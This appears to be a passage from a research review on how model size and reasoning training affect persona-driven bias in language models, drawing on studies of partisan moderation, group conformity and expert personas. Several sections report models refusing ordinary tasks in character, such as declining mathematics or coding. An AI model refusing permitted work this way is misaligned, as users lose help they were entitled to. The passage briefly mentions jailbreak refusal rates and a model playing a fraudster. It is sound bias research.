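Between the two Llama models, the gap grows by 11 to 14 points, which is strong amplification by the measure defined at the start. The amplification is uneven across the two sides. Almost all of the 16-point figure comes from right-wing characters, who caught 75.9 per cent of abuse of right-wingers but only 41.4 per cent of abuse of left-wingers. Left-wing characters caught both kinds at about the same rate.

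The dataset has no harmless posts, so the larger gap could still reflect a readiness to treat any criticism of one's own side as abuse.

### How far the result supports the argument

Overall accuracy barely reflects how personas change a model's judgments. On the general hate-speech texts, Llama-3.1-8B was right 77.4 per cent of the time without a persona and 78.7 per cent with one, averaged over all characters. For the 70B model, the figures were 78.0 and 78.3 per cent. But the 70B model's libertarian-left characters caught 83.5 per cent of the hateful texts and its authoritarian-right characters caught 73.8 per cent, while the same two groups were only about 3 points apart in the 8B model. The 70B characters that caught more hateful texts also wrongly flagged more non-hateful ones, so their overall accuracy was nearly the same.

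The accuracy figures also complicate the argument from capability, because without a persona the larger Llama was less than one percentage point better at the task than the smaller one. Greater skill at recognising hate speech therefore does not explain why its personas were more partisan. More likely, the larger model understood the personas better or followed them more closely, which fits how larger models answered the Political Compass Test.

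Better instruction following may explain much of the difference between the two Llama models, because the prompt was close to an instruction to be biased. It instructed the model to judge strictly from the character's perspective and to reflect the character's "likely values, biases, worldview" and sensitivity to hateful content. A model that follows this instruction better will produce more partisan verdicts. The difference might be smaller with a prompt that contained only "you are a conservative voter" and a request for the correct answer.

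The way the researchers chose the characters could also inflate the difference. They picked the most extreme characters separately for each model, based on that model's own answers to the Political Compass Test. Larger models spread their characters over more of the compass, so the 70B model's extremes may lie further apart than the 8B model's. Some of the chosen characters are barely political. The published examples of the libertarian left include a graduate student who organises protests and a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. If the smaller model's selection contained more characters like the sports fan, its left and right groups would have had less to disagree about.

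Supporters of the amplification view could reply that telling a socialist from a sports fan is part of being a more capable model. That is a fair point, but it means the result reflects both how well models sort characters and how they judge posts. Running both Llama models on the same 400 characters, chosen by human readers, would separate the two.

The size comparison is also narrow because Llama 3.1 is the only family with two text models in the study. Qwen2.5-32B has an intermediate congruence gap, as its size would suggest, but it comes from another developer and was trained on different data, and Civelli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences limit the comparison. It is reasonable to conclude that a larger model can be more partisan under a persona, as it was in the Llama pair, but the study doesn't show how often this happens in other families.

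None of these results tests the part of the argument about reasoning. No model in the Civelli study had reasoning training, and the prompt required a verdict in a fixed format with no other text, so no model could write out the kind of justification that Leibo and colleagues imagine. Bernardelle and colleagues ran a small check with 100 assigned characters on GPT-5.1, a newer commercial model that can reason before it answers, but they switched reasoning off. The political labels moved its answers in the same directions as those of the large open models.

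## The view that more capable models correct toward the evidence

Better reasoning could also weaken persona-driven bias, because a model that can work out an answer may rely less on what its persona would say. In the gun-ban task, a model that calculates both rates can identify which group of cities did better, whichever party the prompt tells it to support. This view extends to models the science comprehension thesis, the idea that people disagree over facts because they have a weak grasp of evidence. If the view is right, the congruence gap should shrink as models become more capable.

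### How ability could reduce the bias

A persona can easily tip the balance when a model finds two verdicts almost equally likely. The same push makes much less difference when the model has strong evidence for one of them. A simple formula shows how this could work for a true-or-false question:

accuracy(congruent) = σ(s + b)

accuracy(incongruent) = σ(s − b)

Here s is how strongly the model's own reading of the evidence favours the correct verdict, and b is how strongly the persona pushes the model toward the verdict that suits the persona. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50 per cent. The values of s and b in the table are invented.

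| Model | s | b | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at the task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Better at the task | 3 | 0.5 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Better at the task, follows the persona more closely | 3 | 1.5 | 99% | 82% | 17 points |
| Weak at the task, follows the persona more closely | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 27% | 61 points |

The persona's influence is equally strong in the first two rows, but the gap falls from 23 points to 5 because the second model interprets the evidence better.

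A capable model may also be better at identifying the persona as irrelevant, which would reduce b itself. A model that consistently ignored the persona on questions of fact would give the same verdict with or without it.

Writing out the reasoning could also help. A one-word answer to the gun-ban question hides the mistake of comparing raw counts. Once a model has written down rates of 75 and 84 per cent, the wrong verdict contradicts its own calculation. The model could still explain the calculation away, as the imagined participant in Leibo and colleagues' theory does, but it would first have to find a reason to dismiss it.

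The formula also allows both views to be partly right. Larger models may both read evidence better and follow personas more closely, and the gap would then depend on which ability grows faster. This could explain why the larger Llama model was more partisan in the hate-speech experiment by Civelli and colleagues. Without a persona, it was barely better at the task than the smaller one, so it had little extra ability to correct the bias with. A fairer test of the correction view would use a task on which the larger model does much better.

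The view applies only to questions that have a right answer. The political statements that Bernardelle and colleagues used have none, so the stronger persona effects they found in larger models are not evidence against it.

### From ChatGPT-3.5 to GPT-4-Turbo

Gupta and colleagues made an early comparison of weaker and stronger models. Their 19 personas covered disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation, and included an atheist, a Hispanic person and a Donald Trump supporter. They compared each with the persona "a human", under which ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as with no persona. To reduce the effect of chance and wording, they ran each persona nine times on each of the 24 question sets, three times under each of three instructions.

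In the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, 80 per cent of the personas showed bias, meaning they lost accuracy on at least one set of questions. For GPT-4-Turbo, a more capable model, the figure was 42 per cent. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-4-Turbo figure represents five of only 12 personas, which the researchers tested with one instruction and a single run. It also counts personas whose overall accuracy differed from the human persona's, rather than those that lost accuracy on any one set.

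Two other models that took the same shorter test allow a better comparison. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 showed bias under all 12 personas, and Llama-2-70b-chat showed it under 10. GPT-4-Turbo also had smaller differences in accuracy between paired personas, such as an atheist and a religious person. Its largest relative drop on any set of questions was about 20 per cent, whereas some drops in the November ChatGPT-3.5 reached 100 per cent.

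GPT-4-Turbo was therefore clearly less biased, but the reason is uncertain. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and the models differ in training as well as ability. The November ChatGPT-3.5 was also more biased than the June version, so newer releases are not always less biased.

#### Refusals in character

Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals to answer. The disabled persona, for example, refused to do mathematics. ChatGPT-3.5, playing a Trump supporter, declined a chemistry question on the grounds that it supported the president's policies and did not focus on science. Refusals made up 58 per cent of the errors under the disabled persona and 49 per cent under the religious one.

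A developer could remove such refusals by training a model to attempt every question, which would lower measured bias even if the model reasoned no better. This may explain some of the difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, although Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from pretraining, later training or fixed rules the developer had added.

Refusals explain much less of the bias under political personas, where they made up fewer than 11 per cent of errors. On the college mathematics questions that ChatGPT-3.5 answered both as a Trump supporter and as a Barack Obama supporter, it still scored 39 per cent lower, in relative terms, as the Trump supporter. Both personas were among the five that still differed from "a human" in GPT-4-Turbo, so the improvement did not remove the effect of political identity.

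#### Telling the model to ignore stereotypes

Gupta and colleagues added instructions telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. These had little consistent effect, which suggests that recognising that a persona is irrelevant is not enough to prevent bias. On world history questions, the disabled persona scored 71 per cent lower than the able-bodied one without a reminder and 64 per cent lower with a warning against stereotypes. One reminder about equal competence increased the gap between the atheist and religious personas in college physics from 58 to 73 per cent.

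Changing the persona worked better. When the prompt described a physically disabled historian instead of a physically disabled person, the gap in world history fell to 2.5 per cent, so ChatGPT-3.5 could evidently answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong. It also rejected the stereotype when asked directly, which suggests that it had the knowledge but did not apply it in character. A more capable model would support the correction view only if it did apply that knowledge in character.

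### Conformity to one's own group

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested more directly whether reasoning reduces the effect of an identity. They used 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, four each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. None had reasoning training. The nine sets of questions included science problems, logic puzzles and a text version of a classic psychology experiment in which people judge the lengths of lines.

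Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. The researchers then showed it the question again, with seven fictional participants all giving the same wrong answer. Conformity is the share of trials in which the model switched to that wrong answer, counting only questions it had first answered correctly.

One sentence in the system prompt stated which group the model belonged to. In the minimal-group condition, it placed the model in Group Blue and the other participants in Group Blue or Group Green. The prompt gave the colours no meaning, because psychologists use empty labels to test whether membership alone can create loyalty. The other two conditions used an identity the model already had, either as an AI among AIs and humans or as a member of its own model family among GPT models. Only the colour condition assigned a new identity, and that identity carried none of the opinions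 or stereotypes that come with a persona such as "you are a conservative voter".

When neither the model nor the participants had a group, conformity was 13.3 per cent. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering reduced it to 6.7 per cent. The table shows conformity when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group or to the other group.

| Groups | Own group, answer only | Other group, answer only | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
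|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

In the answer-only condition, models followed their own group more often than an unlabelled group, and the other group less often. The meaningless colour labels had the largest overall effect, because models in Group Blue rarely followed a Green majority. Group membership affected models less than it affects people. In the 1990 experiment on which Soffer and colleagues based theirs, conformity rose from 32 per cent to 58 per cent when the majority was the participant's own group and fell to 8 per cent when it was not.

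When a wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding one participant from the other group who gave the right answer raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. With reasoning, this addition made almost no difference on average. Identity still had one helpful effect, as a correct participant from the model's own group reduced conformity from 5.6 to 3.9 per cent when the wrong majority came from the other group.

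The researchers also labelled participants as safety-aligned or not, without telling the model its own status. Conformity was 19.6 per cent when the wrong majority was labelled safety-aligned and 6.2 per cent when it was not. They tested this only without reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning would protect a model from a false claim of authority.

#### Whether the group effect disappears

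Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises the group effects, because only the two small differences in the colour condition remained statistically significant when compared with an unlabelled majority. But conformity was already low, which left less room for differences, and 12 models provide limited power to detect small ones. On average, a model's own group still raised conformity by 1.3 points (margin of error −0.2 to 2.8), compared with 3.5 points in the answer-only condition. The relative effect changed little, with conformity to the model's own group 26 per cent higher than to the unlabelled majority without reasoning and 20 per cent higher with it.

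Comparing the two groups directly is a stronger test. With reasoning, models conformed to their own group 8.1 per cent of the time and to the other group 5.6 per cent, a significant difference (p = 0.0011). Group identity therefore still affected how often they conformed.

The effect was much smaller than before, though. The difference between the two groups is close to a congruence gap if we treat the answer from the model's own group as the one that suits its identity. In the colour condition, this gap falls from 12.2 points to 3.2, an amplification of about −9 points. That is a large correction, at least for an identity as minimal as a colour.

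The earlier formula can estimate how much of the fall could come from greater accuracy alone. Fitted to the average rates in the table, it gives s = 2.05 and b = 0.45 for the answer-only condition, and s = 2.63 and b = 0.20 with reasoning. If only s had changed, the average gap would have fallen from 9.1 points to about 6, but it fell to 2.4. Reasoning therefore seems to have weakened the influence of identity itself. The calculation is rough because it treats 12 different models as one.

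The experiment also included only wrong majorities, so a model that became less likely to follow anyone would look as if it had become better at judging evidence. Soffer and colleagues cite other work that found step-by-step reasoning also makes models less likely to accept a correct majority. Adding correct majorities to the experiment would show whether reasoning improves judgment or only makes models more independent.

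The result also concerns a prompt and not reasoning training, which may itself change how closely a model follows an assigned identity.

#### Model size and difficult questions

The same study supports the idea that social pressure affects models more when they are uncertain. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. Larger models solved more questions when answering alone, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and conformity was −0.47 in the answer-only condition, which could be due to chance, and −0.78 with reasoning, which is unlikely to be.

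These correlations describe conformity to a majority without group labels. They show that larger models were harder to mislead when they reasoned, but they don't show that group identity affected larger models less.

### Smaller persona effects in newer experiments

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Gupta and colleagues' design. It tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about the culture of Nigeria's Igbo people, in English and in Igbo. Each of the ten personas combined one of five social roles, such as a professor or a married woman, with one of two Nigerian states. Each question had the same correct answer for every persona.

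Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, showed the widest gap between personas. It scored 4.7 points higher as a professor than as a widowed woman, a difference that fits a stereotype about education. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had gaps of at most 0.8 points. The researchers class these two as frontier models, although developers have since released much stronger ones. Greater capability may not explain the smaller gaps, because the three models come from different developers and the two frontier models' high scores, such as GPT-4o mini's average of 93 per cent, left less room for a persona to affect the results.

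Results for the other models are less consistent. Llama 3.3 70B lost a significant amount of accuracy under nine of the ten personas, while the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8 and 13 points under every persona. Uzor and colleagues suggest that any persona prompted the smaller model to answer more carefully, an effect unrelated to identity. The smaller model's 4.7-point gap is therefore the better measure of its bias.

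The study also included two reasoning-trained models. GPT-OSS 120B's score changed by only 0.3 points on average when it was given a persona, and none of the ten personas had a significant effect. This fits the correction view, but an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model without reasoning training showed no significant effects either. The smaller reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, lost 8.5 points, but this is weak evidence of bias because the model often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no answer.

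Differences between personas in small models may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas in 48 settings that varied the persona instruction, the question format and the randomness of the output. It scored how much the ranking of personas changed between settings, giving more weight to changes between personas whose accuracies were further apart. The score fell from 18.8 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 5.8 in one with 8 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, it fell from 14.3 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion, then rose slightly to 4.8 at 14 billion.

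Researchers who test only one prompt wording could mistake a small model's sensitivity to wording for bias. A larger model would then appear to have corrected a bias when it was only less sensitive to the prompt. Larger models are not reliably less sensitive, even with simple personas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details about a favourite colour significantly affected Llama 3.1-70B on 59 per cent of tasks, compared with 14 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

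## The view that neither size nor reasoning has a general effect

On the third view, model size and reasoning training have no consistent effect on persona-driven bias, whereas the first two views share the assumption that capability moves it in one direction. Whether a larger or reasoning-trained model improves more at reading the evidence or at following the persona depends on the task, the kind of persona and what post-training taught the model to do with a system prompt. On this view, "capability" is too broad a category to be treated as the cause.

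Size can still matter a great deal in particular cases. The larger Llama model was more partisan than the smaller one when judging abusive posts, and GPT-4-Turbo was less biased than ChatGPT-3.5. On this view, researchers can't use either result to predict how size will affect bias in another model family or on another task. The view would be wrong if size changed bias in the same direction in most families and on most kinds of task.

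### The Principled Personas experiment

The best support for this view comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who tested three sizes each of Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on 27 tasks totaling 21,575 questions. Fourteen tasks are exam subjects such as law and physics, eight are mathematics, four are puzzles and other reasoning problems, and one tests common misconceptions. Every question has a known answer. None of the nine models had reasoning training, so the study tests only whether size matters. None of the personas was political.

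Each persona was one sentence with one attribute. Twelve gave the model a name and six gave it a favourite colour. Others gave it a level of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, or a field of expertise. Some expert personas, such as "an expert in math", stayed the same for a whole task. A language model wrote the other expert personas to suit each question, at three levels of specialisation. For example, a question about ancient Crete might get an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation.

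The researchers defined two measures besides robustness, which is the worst change in accuracy under any irrelevant persona. Below, M(expert) is accuracy under an expert persona, and M(∅) is accuracy with no persona.

expertise advantage = M(expert) − M(∅)

fidelity = τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

An expert persona should not reduce performance, so expertise advantage should not be negative. Robustness should be zero. Fidelity is Kendall's rank correlation between the expected and actual order of the personas' scores. C is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order, and D is the number in the reverse order. A fidelity of 1 means that accuracy rises with every step in education or expertise, and −1 means that it falls with every step.

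Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Gemma-2-27B was one of the worse cases. When it played a highly specialised expert, it lost accuracy on 22 per cent of tasks and gained accuracy on half as many.

Names and colours did more harm. They caused the drops of almost 30 points mentioned earlier and had a significant effect on 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. The relevant attributes had much weaker effects on average. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points with each extra level of education, 0.8 with each extra level of specialisation, and 0.2 with each step closer to the question's field.

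#### Which measures rose with size

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each measure. They sorted the models into four size classes (2–3, 7–9, 27 and 70–72 billion parameters) and accounted for differences between model families and tasks.

| Measure | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|
| Robustness to irrelevant details | No significant effect |
| Fidelity to level of education | No significant effect |
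| Fidelity to level of specialisation | No significant effect |
| Fidelity to field of expertise | Significant increase |
| Advantage of experts fixed for the task | No significant effect |
| Advantage of experts written for the question | Significant increase |

Larger models were therefore better at using expertise that fitted the question, but no less likely to be thrown by a favourite colour.

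The result for education shows how an average can hide real effects. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order on 51 to 88 per cent of tasks, while the smaller models in those families mostly showed no significant order. The Qwen models showed little order at any size. Whether fidelity to education appears to grow with size therefore depends on which model family is tested.

The task predicted the effect of an expert persona more consistently than model size did. In all nine models, expert personas helped or had no effect on history questions, and hurt or had no effect on physics and engineering questions.

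### How fidelity can rise while robustness stays flat

Fidelity measures the response to details that should matter, and robustness the response to details that should not. A model can improve at one without improving at the other, as in this example with invented accuracies:

| Persona | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 74% |
| Expert in an unrelated field | 60% | 70% |
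| Expert in a related field | 59% | 72% |
| Expert in the field of the question | 62% | 75% |
| Worst of the favourite colours | 56% | 69% |

The three experts form three pairs. In the smaller model, two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. In the larger model, all three pairs are in the expected order, so τ = 1. Both models lose 5 points under the worst colour, so robustness is −5 for both.

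A party label has no bearing on whether a headline is true, so a robust model should ignore it when judging the headline. But the label is highly informative about which verdict the character would like, and a model with good persona fidelity has learned to use that kind of information. Neither the robustness measure nor the fidelity measure can predict which tendency will be stronger, so the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues are only indirect evidence about the congruence gap.

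The distinction also explains how the first two views can both cite sound results. Supporters of the amplification view cite results on fidelity. Bernardelle and colleagues found a wider political range in larger models, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a similar pattern across four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The larger models formed more distinct political clusters under assigned personas, and only they made use of longer descriptions. However, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-7B played sociodemographic personas better than Llama-3.3-70B, although those two models come from different developers.

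Supporters of the correction view can cite *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), which found that political bias scores appeared to fall with size across Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. That test assigned no identity, so it doesn't conflict with the hate-speech result from the same family, because a model that is less biased by default can still shift further when a prompt tells it to.

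### Prompts that helped only the largest models

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three kinds of prompt to make the models more robust. They instructed the model not to let attributes irrelevant to the task influence its reasoning, had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, or combined both methods. Across all nine models, these prompts reduced the benefit of expert personas and did not improve robustness. But in the two largest, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, robustness improved significantly and expert personas still did no harm.

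This gives the correction view conditional support, because a large model could disregard an irrelevant persona when told to, whereas similar warnings about stereotypes had little effect on ChatGPT-3.5. Under the ordinary prompt, without that instruction, size had no significant effect on robustness.

The skill may be instruction following, which the amplification view also relies on. Llama-3.1-70B gave more partisan verdicts than the smaller model when Civelli and colleagues asked it to reflect a character's biases, and it became more stable when Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked it to leave out irrelevant attributes. The latter group's revision prompts also showed the model its own persona-free answer. The model could become more robust by repeating that answer, without any better judgment, and the researchers think this kind of anchoring explains why fidelity often fell.

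### The 162-role experiment and what followed

The best-known earlier result comes from *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* by Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), who later revised the paper to include models from 2024. They tested models from four families on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 subjects, using 162 roles such as "lawyer" and "mother-in-law". Two of their four prompt wordings assigned the role to the model and the other two assigned it to the user, so the averages combine the effects of the model's role and the user's role. Most models had to reply with only an option number.

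No role did significantly better than having none. A role that matched the subject of the question raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the answers raised accuracy considerably, but with 162 attempts at every question, luck would produce some of that rise. The researchers' methods for choosing a role in advance did little better than choosing at random, and they concluded that the effects of personas may be largely unpredictable.

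Overall, the researchers found that sensitivity to roles did not rise or fall with model size. More roles harmed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than the 8-billion one, which they took as a possible effect of scale, but Qwen2.5 was insensitive to all 162 roles at both 7 and 72 billion parameters.

Later work has overturned part of this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that names and colours often affected Qwen2.5-72B, so its insensitivity in the earlier experiment did not extend to other tasks and personas. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) used a larger version of the same kind of exam and found that expert personas clearly reduced accuracy, from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with the shortest and 66.3 per cent with the longest.

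### What varies instead of capability

#### The task

Hu and colleagues found that expert personas helped on tasks that depended on format, tone or caution but hurt recall of facts. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) finds a similar split within question answering. An expert prompt raised the average quality score trivially on requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.387, and lowered it from 4.435 to 4.330 on questions that asked for an explanation of a concept. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, found that models also kept to their personas more consistently on more structured tasks.

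#### Post-training

Hu and colleagues also ranked their models by how much developers had optimised them to follow instructions. When given a persona, the more optimised models lost more accuracy on the exam and improved more at refusing harmful requests. If this holds generally, a small model with heavy instruction tuning could react more to a persona than a large model with little. The evidence is thin because the study had only six models, which differ in more than their tuning.

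Two of the six models in the same study had learned to reason by distillation, or training on reasoning traces written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Under almost any persona, these two scored higher on reasoning, coding and science questions, the subjects that dominated the distillation data, and lower on writing, role-play and the humanities. A persona from the wrong field worked at least as well as the matching expert. The researchers infer that a longer prompt of any kind triggered habits the models had learned in distillation. On this evidence, reasoning training changes the effect of a persona, but the direction of the change depends on the training data. Models trained by reinforcement learning might behave differently.

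A user's identity can still affect a model's accuracy after reasoning training. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models and found that three, including DeepSeek-R1, were significantly more accurate on biomedical questions when the user's background suited the subject. Across the six models, unrelated backgrounds reduced accuracy on those questions by up to 55 per cent of its original level. These identities described the user, not the model.

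#### The developer

Two models of about equal capability can respond very differently to the same persona. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI, on 12 programming tasks. One persona was a description, several paragraphs long, of a research librarian called Linnea, with no instruction about whether or how to write code. Without a persona, Opus passed 92 per cent of the tests and GPT-5.5 passed 97 per cent. With the Linnea persona, Opus passed only 67 per cent. Of its 60 responses, 55 included a disclaimer, such as a statement that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and 12 contained no code. GPT-5.5 passed 95 per cent with the same persona and never gave a disclaimer.

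The researchers, who work at Bluebear Security, preregistered their test of whether persona effects differ between the two models. They noticed the librarian's refusals only afterwards, so that part is exploratory. A librarian might well be unable to code, which makes this a weaker case of bias than portraying a disabled person as unable to do mathematics. Still, a model far more capable than ChatGPT-3.5 refused in character here, while the other model did not. Such refusals had looked like a fault of ChatGPT-3.5 that better models no longer had.

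A comparison of eight models shows that the developer can matter much more than size. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests in which real users had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist, and wrote a version of each without the role. They added checkable rules to both versions, such as answering in exactly eight sentences. The table gives the change in percentage points when the role was present.

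| Model | Follows the added rules | Depth of expert content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 |

The first column measures a kind of robustness, because being a cardiologist has no bearing on how many sentences to write. Among the Qwen models, a hundredfold increase in size makes the loss about 4 points worse, while the loss varies by 13 points between developers. The gain in expert depth barely changes with size but ranges from zero to 20 points across families. The Qwen family's large gains need some caution because the largest Qwen model also did the scoring, although judges from three other developers confirmed that the average effect was positive. The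 size range is also narrower than it looks, since the largest model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each word.

### Whether the tests are too noisy to show an effect

Sceptics can object that poor measurement would also produce mixed results. If every study is noisy, a real trend with model size will appear in some studies and not in others, and "no significant effect" will mean only that a study was not sensitive enough to detect the trend.

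The robustness measure could partly reflect chance because it takes the worst of many personas. Suppose that names and colours had no effect, and that each comparison independently had a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant drop by luck. Without a correction for choosing the worst persona, the worst of six colours would look harmful on 1 − 0.975⁶ = 14 per cent of tasks, and the worst of twelve names on 26 per cent. Chance could therefore explain the lowest rate in the study, 14 per cent for colours in the smallest Qwen model, but not the highest, 59 per cent, or drops of almost 30 points. The same regressions also showed an effect of size on two other measures, so the design could detect such effects.

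Noise is a poor explanation for the other results. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, a program, not a judge, checks the rules, and the loss stayed the same when they adjusted for the length of the answers. The loss is also large and hardly changes with model size. Noise tends to blur differences between models, yet Salomon and colleagues found a difference in correctness that would arise by chance less than once in a million.

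The effect of a persona can also rise and then fall as models grow. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, gave models personality traits by amplifying or suppressing particular neurons instead of writing a prompt. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the effect on instruction following was strong at every size. On two reasoning tests, it peaked at 7 billion and had nearly disappeared at 14 billion. A study of the same models would therefore have found that size strengthens the effect if it stopped at 7 billion, or that size weakens it if it compared only the two largest. Prompted personas might not follow this curve. High and low settings of the same trait, such as extraversion, moved average scores on one reasoning test and on instruction following in the same direction, which suggests that altering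 the neurons mattered more than the personality it was meant to produce.

The objection still has some merit because so few model families have been compared at several sizes. If size increased persona-driven bias in 70 per cent of all families, most people would call that a general tendency, yet three families chosen at random would still show mixed results 63 per cent of the time. The mixed results from Gemma, Llama and Qwen are therefore good evidence that the effect of size is not the same in every family, but only weak evidence against a general tendency. Determining whether there is such a tendency would require measuring the congruence gap at two or more sizes in perhaps a dozen families, using the same items and personas.

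## Whether a persona-consistent answer is a bias or good role-play

Suppose a user tells a model to answer as a conservative voter and asks whether a headline is true. The headline is true and embarrasses Republicans, and the model answers "false". The persona may have distorted the model's judgment, or the model may have done what the user asked, since many conservative voters would doubt that headline. The congruence gap is the same in both cases, so a larger gap in a more capable model could mean worse judgment or better role-play.

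### The role-play reading

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) support the role-play interpretation in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and if the text opens by describing a character, the most likely continuation is something that character would say. They argue that it makes little sense to speak literally of a model's beliefs, and that a chatbot's behaviour is "role-play all the way down". If so, the model has no sincere opinion for a persona to distort.

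They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions has an object in mind, but a model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reply. It treats characters the same way, narrowing a range of possible characters as the conversation goes on. The prompt "You are a conservative voter" leaves that range wide. It includes both people who would accept the unwelcome headline and people who would reject it, so one sampled answer reveals little about how the model plays the part.

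Shanahan and colleagues count even honest mistakes as role-play. A model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as champions, and they describe it as playing a well-informed person from 2018. But if right and wrong answers are all role-play, the theory alone can't distinguish obedience to a persona from misjudgment.

Their paper also concerns base models, which have had no post-training, and leaves open how further training affects the comparison. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the comparison to trained chatbots. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users normally talk to. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tries to locate this default character among the others by measuring a model's internal activity as it plays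 each of them. If Marks and colleagues are right, the usual no-persona condition measures the Assistant rather than a neutral baseline.

Marks and colleagues distinguish a faithful actor, who sets personal aims aside while in character, from an unfaithful one, who lets those aims change the performance. They are describing an actor behind the Assistant, but the distinction also fits an Assistant playing a conservative voter. One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user said they would assign a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. When asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before post-training showed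 no such preference.

### When the user wanted the right answer

Critics of the role-play reading can reply that a user who wanted a correct answer still gets a wrong one. When ChatGPT-3.5 played a physically disabled person, Gupta and colleagues found signs of the model's false assumptions in 96 per cent of their question sets. A student who asked for help with mathematics and was refused would gain nothing from learning that the refusal was in character. Shanahan and colleagues similarly point out that if a model with access to email or a bank account plays a fraudster, its victims lose real money.

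Whether a persona-consistent answer is a bias therefore depends largely on what the prompt asks. "Would this voter believe the headline?" and "Is the headline true?" have different correct answers, and a persona prompt often leaves unclear which question the model should answer. In the partisan moderation experiment by Civelli and colleagues, the prompt told the model to reflect the character's biases, which is close to asking the first question.

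Good role-play should also match how real people answer. In the large replication by Stagnaro and colleagues, the human gap was 9.3 points. If a model playing the same people had a gap of 40 points, it would portray them inaccurately as well as judge poorly. ChatGPT-3.5 fails by this standard too, since disability does not stop people doing mathematics. Calling a wrong answer good role-play requires a comparison with human answers, and most persona experiments don't include one.

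### Tests that separate obedience from misjudgment

Four changes to an experiment could help to show whether a model is obeying the persona or misjudging the evidence.

| Test | Expected if the model is obeying | Expected if it is misjudging |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the persona to give the true answer even if it is unwelcome | The gap closes | The gap remains |
| End the role-play and ask again | The model corrects itself | The model repeats the error |
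| Ask what such a person would answer, without playing them | The prediction matches the answer given in character | The answer given in character contains errors that the prediction does not |
| Assign a persona with no bearing on the question | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |

#### Asking the persona to be accurate

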